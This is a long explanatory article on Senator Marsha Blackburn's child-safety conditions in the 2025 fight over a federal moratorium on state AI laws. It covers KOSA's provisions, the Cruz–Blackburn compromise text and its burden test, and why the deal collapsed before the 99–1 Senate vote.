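# Marsha Blackburn's child-safety demands in the 2025 talks on federal preemption of state AI laws

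## The Kids Online Safety Act and the proposed moratorium on state AI laws

In the summer of 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, said that Congress could not stop states from making their own laws on artificial intelligence until it had passed federal protections for children online. On 29 June she agreed to a compromise on such a ban with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, but she withdrew from it the next day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, to strike the ban from that year's budget bill.

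Blackburn said the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill she had sponsored for years, and "an online privacy framework" had to come before a moratorium on state AI laws. She called both "federally preemptive legislation" in a statement quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025).

### Preemption

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. In June 2025, Maine enacted a law barring companies from letting an AI chatbot pass for a human without clearly telling the consumer. Suppose, for example, that Congress then required every chatbot to give one such notice at the start of a conversation. Maine could also require hourly reminders if Congress meant its rule as a minimum, but not if Congress meant it as a maximum.

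The 2025 proposal, which became known as the moratorium, would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI, for ten years at first and for five in the compromise, without putting a federal rule in their place. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, Cantwell included Maine's law among those the moratorium would have blocked. Blackburn's demand was aimed at the lack of federal rules to replace such laws.

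### What KOSA would require

The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (S. 1748, 2025) applies to online platforms, online video games, messaging applications and video streaming services that minors use or are reasonably likely to use. It defines a minor as anyone under 17 and an online platform as a service that predominantly provides a community forum for user-generated content, such as a social network. The bill excludes email, broadband providers, nonprofits, schools, libraries, most news sites and business software.

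Neither list includes AI developers. A chatbot inside Instagram would be part of a covered platform. A stand-alone chatbot is harder to classify, since it is hardly a community forum and the bill does not define "messaging application." As introduced, KOSA applies to AI mainly through the recommendation systems and chatbots that social media companies run, so it would not have replaced most of the state AI laws that the moratorium threatened.

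The core of the bill is a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. Under section 102 a platform must "exercise reasonable care" when it creates a design feature and puts it into use, so as to prevent or reduce these harms to minors:

- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviors;
- depressive and anxiety disorders, where the symptoms are objectively verifiable and clinically diagnosable and relate to compulsive use of the platform;
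- patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage;
- physical violence, or online harassment serious enough to affect a major life activity;
- sexual exploitation and abuse;
- the distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol;
- financial harms from unfair or deceptive practices.

A platform is responsible for such a harm only if a reasonable and prudent person would agree that the platform could have foreseen it and that the design feature contributed to it. "Design feature" means anything that will get minors to visit more often, stay longer or be more active, including infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications, rewards for time spent, filters that alter a face, and automated systems that use a user's personal data.

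If a video app kept recommending extreme dieting clips to a 14-year-old, the legal question would be whether the company took reasonable care in designing the feed. The company would have no duty to stop her from searching for the same clips herself, and no government body could enforce the duty based on the viewpoints users express. Critics doubt that design and speech could be separated this way in practice.

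Under Section 103, a platform that knows a user is a minor must offer settings that limit who can contact the minor, hide personal data, curb features that prolong use, restrict location sharing and let the minor opt out of personalized recommendations. Each setting must default to the most protective level the platform offers, and a parent can loosen it. Platforms must also give parents tools to restrict purchases and screen time, and these tools must be on by default for children under 13.

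"Knows" covers actual knowledge and knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances," but the bill does not require anyone to verify ages. A platform with no reason to suspect that a user is 15 therefore does not have to give that user the protective settings, although the duty of care does not depend on such knowledge.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, would be the bill's main enforcer and would treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice. State attorneys general could sue over the safeguards and the disclosure and transparency rules. They could not sue over the duty of care, and section 109 would also bar them from using a breach of that duty as the basis for liability under state law. Enforcement of the duty of care, KOSA's strongest provision, would therefore depend on the FTC's priorities.

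Section 301 of KOSA (S. 1748) would preempt a state law only to the extent that it conflicts with the act, and states would remain free to enact laws that provide "greater protection to minors." This minimum standard is hard to reconcile with Blackburn's description of KOSA as "federally preemptive." Had Congress passed the bill as written, states would have kept nearly all of their child-safety laws, and any real bar on state action would have required a separate measure. On this reading, Blackburn was asking for federal protections first and limits on the states afterwards.

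### From the 91–3 vote to reintroduction

Blackburn wrote KOSA with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. On 30 July 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, 2024) for S. 2073, which combined KOSA with an update of the 1998 children's privacy law. The count therefore reflects support for the package as a whole.

The House never voted on the Kids Online Safety Act. Its Energy and Commerce Committee narrowed the duty of care to physical violence and harassment, according to The Washington Times (2024). Axios' *House leadership punts kids online safety to next year* (2024) reported that Republican leaders still opposed both the duty of care and the new power for the FTC because they thought these could lead to censorship. A Republican congressional aide told Axios that the bill would pass that day if the leadership allowed a vote.

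By mid-December Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. were urging Speaker Mike Johnson to hold a vote on the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Johnson declined and said of the bill that "you've got to get this one right," according to The Journal's *Despite strong bipartisan support, bill to protect kids online fails to advance*. KOSA died when that Congress ended.

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the Kids Online Safety Act on 14 May 2025, this time with both Senate leaders, the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Chuck Schumer, as original cosponsors. Blackburn's speech, in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2025), was mostly about social media. She spoke about drug dealers, bullying and predators, and said Meta had valued each child at $247.

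She also spoke at some length about AI. Citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, she described chatbots on Meta's services that had held sexual conversations with users who presented themselves as minors. She was already treating AI as a child-safety issue nearly seven weeks before the Senate voted on the moratorium.

The bill went to the Commerce Committee, where Cruz, soon to be the moratorium's chief advocate in the Senate, controlled its next step. The committee did not advance it until 5 August 2026, in amended form, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

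### The House's ten-year ban

The moratorium began in the House as a few paragraphs in a budget bill of more than a thousand pages. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025, according to the privacy association IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have kept such laws and passed new ones. The same section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems, and it placed no obligation on AI companies.

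The moratorium's definitions covered much more than chatbots. They defined an "automated decision system" as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making." A state law on the feeds that social media companies show to teenagers could plausibly fit that definition, which was the obvious danger for a senator with Blackburn's interests.

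One of the proposed moratorium's two exceptions spared any provision that carried a criminal penalty. A state could therefore have kept prosecuting people under a criminal statute on AI-generated sexual images of children, but it could not have enforced a civil rule requiring chatbot companies to post suicide hotline information.

The other exception is harder to interpret. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, read it as protecting both laws of general application and laws meant to speed the spread of AI. But the drafters joined its conditions with "and," so a law had to meet all of them. The law's primary purpose and effect had to be removing obstacles to AI or streamlining its adoption. It could not impose a substantive requirement on AI unless federal law also imposed that requirement or a general law treated comparable non-AI systems in the same way. Any fees had to be reasonable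 and based on cost.

Read literally, the first condition excludes an ordinary consumer protection statute, because the statute's purpose is to protect consumers. A state could have argued that such a statute does not "regulate" AI and so needs no exception. That argument might well have succeeded, but the state would have had to make it in court.

### The Senate's broadband condition

In the Senate, the ban ran into a procedural problem. Republicans, who held 53 seats, were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most contested legislation needs. Under the Byrd rule, a reconciliation bill cannot include provisions that do not affect the budget or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to a policy goal.

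Any senator can object under the rule, and the presiding officer decides on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) explains that waiving the decision takes 60 votes. A plain ban on state enforcement has almost no effect on federal spending. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank critical of the moratorium, judged it unlikely to survive.

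Cruz responded by turning the ban into a condition on federal money. His committee's 5 June text added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which funds high-speed internet in the states, and made eligibility depend on pausing state and local AI regulation. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) described it as a replacement for the House's ten-year ban. A 25 June revision renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and tied it more closely to the BEAD money, and the parliamentarian allowed it.

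On paper, a state could now keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the money, a choice the House would have denied it. The amount was fiercely disputed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* presented the condition as part of an optional $500 million. By that account, a state that wanted no new money would have lost nothing by refusing.

In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell argued that the whole $42.45 billion program was at risk. The Commerce Department had already committed the money to states, but her argument relied on a power to "deobligate" grants, or cancel those commitments. Under the new text, the department's telecommunications agency could take back a state's grant and then commit the money again, and the AI condition would apply to the new commitment.

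Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the June text allowed money to be taken back from a state for "an insufficient level of performance" as well as on grounds related to AI. A state that had never applied for the new money could still have been bound by its terms.

Cantwell opposed the measure, but outside lawyers read it much as she did. Arnold and Bullock (2025), writing for the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that the plain text would affect all $42.45 billion. They acknowledged that a court might disagree but thought this outcome the most likely, and they treated it as a Byrd rule defect that the drafters ought to fix. Their analysis still applied to the 30 June version, after Cruz's clarification, and he and Cantwell still disagreed on the point that day (Neenan, 2025). A cautious governor would have had to assume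 that the state's entire broadband grant was at risk.

### Tennessee's voice and likeness law

Blackburn's home state gave her a reason to care about the moratorium. In March 2024 Tennessee, whose capital is the center of the country music business, enacted the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act. State law already protected a person's name, photograph and likeness against unauthorized use, and the act added the person's voice, including simulations of it. It also made people liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission.

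The clause on software was the part at risk of preemption, because it directly regulates a kind of AI tool and would have been hard to defend as a general law. The House text also left unclear whether its ban on enforcement by a "State" applied to suits that musicians and record companies can bring themselves.

In her statement abandoning the deal, Blackburn warned that technology companies could continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives." Some of those creators were her constituents, and the compromise she had negotiated with Cruz listed laws on name, image, voice and likeness alongside laws on child online safety.

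## Four positions on child safety and preemption

### Blackburn: federal protections first

Blackburn did not object to preemption itself. In the last week of June 2025 she pitched Cruz a pause on state AI laws that included exemptions, according to Axios' *Blackburn to offer amendment to strip AI pause from budget bill* (2025). The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that she had proposed a two-year limit. When she settled for five years, she said she was pleased that Cruz would exempt state laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals," Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025) reported. She called moving forward with a federal preemption standard "imperative" in a CNBC article by Ian Thomas.

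In the 30 June statement that Hendrix quoted, Blackburn called the compromise text "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." She objected to the timing of preemption, saying that until Congress had passed KOSA and a privacy law, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens."

She gave her reason on the Senate floor the next morning. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). She listed what Congress had not passed: online privacy legislation, the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights against unauthorized digital replicas of their voice or likeness, and the COPIED Act, a bill on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. She said the states had passed such laws. "They're the ones that are protecting children in the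 virtual space," she said in a longer excerpt quoted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025).

Blackburn made the argument most fully in a 7 July op-ed, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025). It cites an Arkansas law against AI-generated sexual images of real people and a North Dakota law against stalking people with AI-powered robots and drones, and it counts more than two dozen states that had enacted AI safeguards within a year. Blackburn wrote that states can respond quickly to a new problem, and that Congress can later "choose among the best of them" if it wants a national standard. She also added the NO FAKES Act to the conditions she had named on 30 June, which were KOSA and a privacy framework.

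Some Republicans drew the opposite lesson from Congress's record. If Congress acts only under pressure, a short freeze on state law might push it to act. Senator Todd Young of Indiana called the moratorium a "hand-forcing mechanism for all of us," according to IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*, and apparently wanted it to last only until the end of President Trump's term.

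The history of KOSA counts against this reply. The bill stalled in 2024 because House leaders disliked its content, and a freeze on state AI laws would not have changed their minds. The freeze might also have given AI companies less reason to accept a federal law, since they would have had no state rules to escape.

### Cruz: a pause with carve-outs

Cruz's case began with competition from China. If the United States lost the AI race, he told the Daily Caller News Foundation, "the Chinese communists will have the dominant economic position for the next generation." He compared the moment to the 1990s, when the Clinton administration regulated the internet lightly, Europe regulated it heavily, and American companies pulled ahead.

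The more specific complaint was that state laws formed a "patchwork." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told Cruz at a hearing in May that he could hardly imagine how his company would comply with "50 different sets of regulation." Large companies can afford the lawyers, but Cruz argued that heavy regulation would drive out small AI companies and leave the market to the giants, so a pause would help "Little Tech." *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, referred to over 1,000 AI-related state laws, although that figure probably counts bills introduced as well as laws passed.

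Cruz denied that preemption would harm children. "Any law of general applicability is not covered," he said of the ten-year version, and he said Tennessee's ELVIS Act and a Texas child-pornography measure would be unaffected. A law of general applicability governs conduct whether or not AI is involved. A fraud statute, for instance, applies whether a swindler uses a telephone or a voice-cloning program. R Street put consumer protection, civil rights law, product recalls and ordinary lawsuits for damages in this category, and thought the compromise's explicit mention of child online safety only clarified an existing exemption. Cruz told CFO Dive, a trade publication, that the deal "preserves the rights of states to protect consumers and content creators."

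His examples of bad state laws partly support him. He attacked Colorado's AI act, which deals with algorithmic discrimination, and a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed, probably the 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from large models. Neither was a child-safety law, so a senator could want to stop both and still want Texas to protect its children. But whether the moratorium covered a law depended mainly on whether the law regulated AI, and only secondarily on its purpose.

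Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, shared many of Cruz's worries and acknowledged the risks of "both overregulation at home and competition from China." But he concluded that the moratorium's broad definitions created "too much risk" for the ELVIS Act, the state's privacy law and Tennessee's ability to deal with unforeseen harms. Seventeen Republican governors also asked congressional leaders to remove the provision.

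The two halves of Cruz's case also conflict. Companies must still comply with every state law that a carve-out saves, so a broad carve-out for children would have left much of the patchwork in place. R Street predicted that states would stretch the exception "to push through many laws that still regulate AI without calling it such." The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected lawsuits over the exceptions to create another patchwork, Andrews reported. Supporters could have answered both objections by narrowing the carve-outs, but then fewer child-safety laws would have survived.

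### Cantwell, Markey and the child-safety groups: no freeze

Cantwell and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted no moratorium of any length. On 30 June, while the compromise was still under consideration, they filed their own amendment to strip the moratorium from the bill. In the Senate Commerce Committee's release, *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids," after the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Markey called it "a wolf in sheep's clothing" that would still prevent states from protecting children online. The release also quoted the Kids Code Coalition, a child-safety group, which said that removing the ban entirely was "the only solution that works for kids and families."

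Their best argument is that children were already using chatbots and state legislators were already writing rules for them. The Senate Commerce Committee listed three proposals: a New York bill requiring chatbot companies to give out suicide hotline information when users discuss self-harm, a Minnesota bill to keep minors off companion chatbots used for recreation, and a North Carolina bill giving chatbot platforms a "duty of loyalty" to their users. KOSA as introduced in 2025 would barely have reached stand-alone chatbots, so the states were ahead of both existing federal law and the federal law Blackburn was demanding.

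Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. In a letter to lawmakers, which Brown and O'Brien quoted, she wrote that without federal action a moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity." Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, objected that the moratorium offered "nothing in return at the federal level."

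Steyer's complaint does not rule out a deal in which Congress offers something in return for preemption. The privacy group EPIC has resisted preemption more consistently, contesting every federal move toward it since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

State legislatures move faster than Congress, but courts have blocked many of their child-safety laws. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026) reported that judges had stopped laws in Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Nebraska and Virginia, partly because of how the laws defined social media. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican who has worked on the House's child-safety legislation, told a hearing in December 2025 that "a law that gets struck down in court does not protect a child." A state law that survives in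 court protects only the children of that state.

These rulings give only limited support for freezing state AI laws. They concern access to social media, and a rule requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine raises different constitutional questions. A court can also strike down one defective law and leave the sound ones in force, which a moratorium would not have done. The rulings are a more serious problem for KOSA, because the First Amendment also binds Congress.

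### Critics who think KOSA too high a price

Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, wants relief from state AI rules but opposes accepting KOSA in exchange. He set out his reasons in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (2026), after news that Blackburn and the White House were discussing such a trade. Loesel calls the bill's reasonable-care standard subjective and expects platforms to "suppress, demote, or age-gate protected speech" to meet it.

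Suppose a young woman posts videos about recovering from anorexia. They may help one teenager and give another ideas for disordered eating. A company that recommends them cannot know which will happen, and the FTC would judge only afterwards whether it had been careful enough. The easiest precaution is to stop recommending the videos to teenagers. Far fewer teenagers would then see them, even without a government order to remove them.

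Another objection concerns KOSA's exemptions, which cover most news and sports sites, among others. Judges often concluded that similar exemptions in state laws favored some speakers or subjects over others, which triggers stricter First Amendment review. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Roll Call that the House and Senate bills raise the same questions as the state laws.

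House Republican leaders had already cited censorship when they held up KOSA in 2024. Their 2026 alternative, the KIDS Act, drops the duty of care and calls for platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address a shorter list of harms. According to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), the list keeps threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception, but omits eating disorders, depression, anxiety and compulsive use. The House thus removed the harms most easily blamed on lawful speech and kept mostly crimes and regulated activities. Even so, the industry group NetChoice said the House version had "the same constitutional shortcomings."

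Markey, who opposed the moratorium from the left, has a related worry about KOSA. After the Commerce Committee approved the bill in August 2026, he said in a statement that he feared it "could be weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people" and accused Trump's FTC of targeting transgender children, but he offered to keep working with the sponsors (Sen. Edward Markey's office, 2026). Loesel fears that the FTC would limit speech the government finds "politically unfavorable." The two men would probably disagree about which speech is in danger, but both object to the discretion the bill gives a federal agency whose leadership changes with the president.

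Blackburn and Blumenthal reply that the duty concerns how companies build their products, not what people say on them. Blackburn's office says in *Blackburn Calls on Congress to Pass Senate Version of KOSA* (2025) that it would stop platforms' "algorithms from pushing dangers on minors" and make companies responsible for "making their own products safer." The sponsors also accepted changes negotiated with the social media company X. They said these changes would ensure that the bill "is not used to stifle expression," according to Clarksville Online's *Marsha Blackburn, Richard Blumenthal Statement on New 'X' Negotiated Kids Online Safety Act Text*. The bill's limit on viewpoint-based enforcement and its exemption for minors' own searches support their case.

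This reply works well for autoplay, late-night notifications and rewards for daily use, which operate the same way regardless of content and which a company can switch off without judging anyone's speech. It works less well for recommendations. The dangers that Blackburn's office wants algorithms to stop pushing include "the promotion of suicide and eating disorders," which a company can identify only by looking at what a post says. A law about design can also fail in court. Utah limited design features that could addict minors to social media, but a court blocked the law because its definition of the covered companies depended on content. KOSA's viewpoint clause should help in court, but it does not remove a company's incentive to be overly cautious.

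Some of the critics also reject the trade itself. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that called the removal of the moratorium a mistake, warned in *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI Deepfakes and Children's Safety* (2026) that combining preemption with bills on children's safety and digital replicas could derail the debate on all three. Loesel thought the trade was bad even for people who want preemption, because the harm to speech would be immediate and the preemption on offer was narrow and still undefined. He argued that Congress can pass the bills separately if they have merit. That is sound advice in general, but KOSA had already passed the Senate 91–3 without being tied to AI preemption and still did not become law.

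### Where the four positions part

These camps disagree partly over whether carve-outs can protect state child-safety laws from a wider ban on state AI regulation. Cruz and R Street thought they could, while Cantwell, Markey and the child-safety groups thought companies would use the carve-outs' wording to challenge the laws in court. Blackburn accepted Cruz's position on 29 June and rejected it the next day.

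The other question is whether Congress will pass a federal law that is worth giving up state laws for. *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety, It Must Earn It* (2026), published by the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, favored displacing only those state laws that directly interfere with a federal one, so that states could still act where Congress had not. Under that rule the states would give up little, but companies would still face much of the patchwork of state laws they complain about. Blackburn will not give up a duty of care, which Loesel thinks is too much to accept in exchange for preemption. When the House produced its version of KOSA in June 2026, Blackburn said that "without a duty of care, Big Tech companies will maintain the status quo."

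## Whether the Cruz–Blackburn compromise protected state child-safety laws, and why it collapsed

### What the amendment changed

The draft Blackburn sent Cruz privately in the last week of June would have exempted state AI laws already in force, civil torts and children's online safety laws, according to Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025). The exemption for existing laws would have protected Tennessee's ELVIS Act, but the text she and Cruz agreed on had no such exemption.

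The Congressional Record (2025) prints that text as amendment 2602. It shortened the moratorium from ten years to five, starting when the budget bill became law. During that time, a state that had accepted any of the new $500 million in broadband and AI money could not enforce a law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The drafters took this ban almost unchanged from the House version.

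The exceptions differed more. A state could still enforce a law whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI. It could also enforce a law that put no substantive requirement on AI, or only requirements that came from federal law or a "generally applicable" law. The compromise joined these conditions with "or" where the House had used "and." This was a real gain for the states, because an ordinary consumer protection statute no longer had to qualify as a measure for promoting AI.

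As examples of generally applicable laws, the drafters listed:

- consumer protection laws against unfair or deceptive business conduct;
- laws on children's safety online;
- laws against sexual abuse images of children;
- laws that let people control the commercial use of their identity, known as rights of publicity;
- laws that protect someone's name, image, voice or likeness.

They added "a body of common law," meaning judge-made rules such as negligence. Under the burden test, the law had to be able to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden," so as "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes of the law or regulation."

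The House test was only whether a general law treated AI the same as other systems doing comparable work, which a judge could often decide by reading the statute. The burden test would have required evidence of what a law cost AI companies and a judgment about whether that cost was too high. The amendment did not define "undue" or "disproportionate."

The drafters also left out the House's exception for provisions that carry a criminal penalty. Prosecutors enforcing criminal laws against AI-generated sexual images of children would have had to rely on the carve-out for child sexual abuse material instead. Courts would almost certainly have upheld those laws, but defendants would have had a new argument against them.

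### A companion-chatbot law under the text

Suppose a state regulates companion chatbots, AI programs designed to act as a friend or romantic partner. Its law requires companies to tell users under 18 that they are talking to a machine, show a suicide hotline number when a user mentions self-harm, and prevent sexual conversations with minors. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. The state has also accepted a share of the $500 million.

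This law regulates AI. The amendment defined an AI system to include any software or application that operates "in whole or in part" using AI, and the law sets rules for how such software must behave.

It also imposes design requirements, so the state would need to find the same requirements in federal law or show that its own law is generally applicable. Congress had not enacted any of the three safeguards. It makes some sense here that Blackburn insisted on federal protections first, because if Congress had already required the hotline notice, a state could have enforced its own version throughout the five years. KOSA would have let states do the same for social media feeds, but hardly for stand-alone chatbots.

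The state would therefore turn to the carve-out for child online safety. But the drafters listed child online safety as an example of generally applicable law, and the state's law applies only to AI. The state would argue that Congress had protected child-safety laws by naming the category. The company would reply that the carve-out covers only child-safety laws that are general, such as one governing every website that minors use. A judge could accept either argument, and the company might win without the court ever applying the burden test.

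If the state got past this point, the next dispute would be over which laws the burden test limits. The test follows the words "a body of common law," so it might limit common law alone. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, thought it more likely that the test governed the whole list. A comma separates the test from the last item, and common law, being general already, is the item least likely to burden AI disproportionately. The comma appears in the Congressional Record, but the Senate Commerce Committee omitted it when quoting the clause in its release of Cantwell's objections.

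Whether the chatbot law would survive depends on how a judge reads "disproportionate." If the judge compared the burden on AI companies with the burden on everyone else, the law would fail almost automatically, because only those companies bear it. If the judge weighed the burden against the law's benefits, the hotline notice should survive easily, but Minnesota's proposal to keep minors off recreational companion chatbots would be harder to defend.

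The reference to the law's "broader underlying purposes" supports reading "disproportionate" as a comparison of burdens and benefits. But "undue" already covers excessive burdens, and courts try to give each word its own meaning, so the obvious remaining meaning of "disproportionate" is unequal treatment of AI.

A judge would probably make the final decision, and the company could sue first. Arnold and Bullock thought that anyone facing enforcement could sue to prevent it. Cantwell and other critics said states would have to prove that their laws were not too burdensome, but the amendment did not assign the burden of proof, so they were predicting what courts would require.

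The Commerce Department would also have had a say, because a state that took the new money would have had to certify to it that the state was complying with the pause. A state that was not complying risked its whole broadband grant. An attorney general who sued a chatbot company might therefore have put that grant at risk, depending on how a judge interpreted "disproportionate," so many would have waited for another state to sue first.

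A state that refused the new money could have kept enforcing its law. Cantwell disputed that states would really be free to refuse, but the critics were not wholly consistent on this point. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) predicted that many states would opt out and leave the patchwork of state laws intact.

### Which reading the words support

Supporters thought the carve-outs protected the child-safety laws they listed. The R Street Institute acknowledged the argument over the burden test and answered, "I do not read it that way," but it gave no alternative reading of the clause. A better defense would have been that courts avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute with no effect, and listing child-safety laws would have had no effect if they all failed the burden test.

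The critics mainly argued that legislators had written many of the listed laws in response to algorithms and AI. Such laws "burden AI systems by design," the coalition wrote in its letter of 30 June. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, called the compromise "dangerously worse than the original version" because it subjected even long-standing common law to the test.

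Cantwell went further, saying the amendment did "nothing to protect kids or consumers." She warned that it would affect thousands of pending lawsuits, including one in which dozens of state attorneys general accuse Meta of designing its platforms to addict teenagers. She overstated the case. Statutes against deceptive business practices apply to every kind of business, and the amendment named such statutes. Meta could have added the burden test to its defenses, but its argument would have been much weaker than a companion chatbot maker's.

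Even the ELVIS Act remained exposed to preemption, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Arnold and Bullock agreed, arguing that laws like it "almost exclusively target AI systems and outputs." The privacy group EPIC (2025) reached the same conclusion.

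They are right about the act's clause on voice-cloning software, which most needed the carve-out and was also the most likely to fail the burden test. Tennessee could have defended the rest of the act as a general law because it protects a person's voice whatever technology an imitator uses.

The amendment's wording supports the critics on the main question. Blackburn had said that Cruz agreed to exempt state laws protecting children, but the amendment exempted them only on a condition that AI-specific laws were the least able to meet. General laws had a good chance of surviving, but they also needed an exemption the least.

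### From the deal to the vote

When Blackburn announced the deal on Sunday, 29 June, she dropped her plan to strike the moratorium from the bill, Axios reported. Arnold and Bullock published their analysis of the burden test at 9:55 that night.

More objections came on Monday. Common Sense Media, a lead signer of the coalition's letter, said the senators had written the text "without our input." Cantwell and Markey filed their amendment to remove the moratorium. The right-wing podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis used Bannon's show *War Room* to attack what they called a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would end legal protections for children and content creators.

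Blackburn withdrew from the compromise that evening. Asked whether she was still negotiating changes, her spokesperson told Axios that she now supported removing the provision. Cruz had not given up. He told the reporter Diego Areas Munhoz that "the night is young," according to a post by Munhoz quoted in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. Munhoz counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium at that point.

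The compromise came up during the Senate's "vote-a-rama," the long series of amendment votes before final passage of a reconciliation bill. Cruz said it "would have passed easily" but "the other side backed out." He added, "In this body, your word is your currency." He then withdrew the amendment and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's motion to strike by voice vote, which does not record individual votes, because many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter." Blackburn asked for a roll call.

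Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reports that she offered the amendment with Cantwell, and that Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, cosponsored it. The Senate adopted it 99–1 at around 4:30 a.m. on Tuesday, 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The Congressional Record dates the vote 30 June because Monday's session ran through the night. The amendment removed both the moratorium and the $500 million.

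Cruz voted to strike his own provision. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only vote against striking it. His reason is unclear. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* says he was voting against all amendments on principle, but seven roll calls earlier he had voted to waive a budget objection to an amendment on tax deductions for teachers and home educators.

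### Why the deal collapsed

In her written statement, Blackburn said that states must remain free to act until Congress had passed KOSA and a privacy law. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress had passed neither when she accepted the deal on Sunday. Her other reason, an objection to the language, could have emerged overnight. She called the current language unacceptable in the statement and said on the Senate floor that "there were problems with the language." She regretted that she and Cruz had not found a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators, attorneys general and the House members who had raised concerns. She did not mention the burden test on either occasion.

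Cobun Zweifel-Keegan wrote in IAPP's *A View from DC* that the coalition's letter appeared to have sparked Blackburn's reversal, and that she walked away when Cruz would not remove the burden test. He gave no source for Cruz's refusal, but his account fits the timing and explains how Blackburn could be "pleased" with the carve-outs on Sunday and reject them on Monday.

Axios judged that Blackburn's main motives were support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for children's online safety. The article's unnamed sources spoke of frustration in both parties and possible damage to later bills, but they did not claim to know why she had changed her mind.

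Other unnamed sources, including Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists, instead credited the outcome entirely to Bannon and Davis, The Verge reported. Davis said that 3,000 people had contacted their senators a total of 9,000 times. If all of those contacts had gone to the 53 Republicans, each office would have received about 170, which is noticeable but not overwhelming. Bannon and Davis were also privately offering Blackburn support, which may have mattered more to a senator about to break her word to a committee chairman.

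Davis may also have influenced the White House. He said he texted President Trump advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House AI adviser David Sacks, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Cruz told the Senate that Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement," but Axios reported that Trump said nothing specific about the ban in public. A public endorsement would have made it much harder for Republicans to abandon the deal. Only Davis's own account links his texts to Trump's silence.

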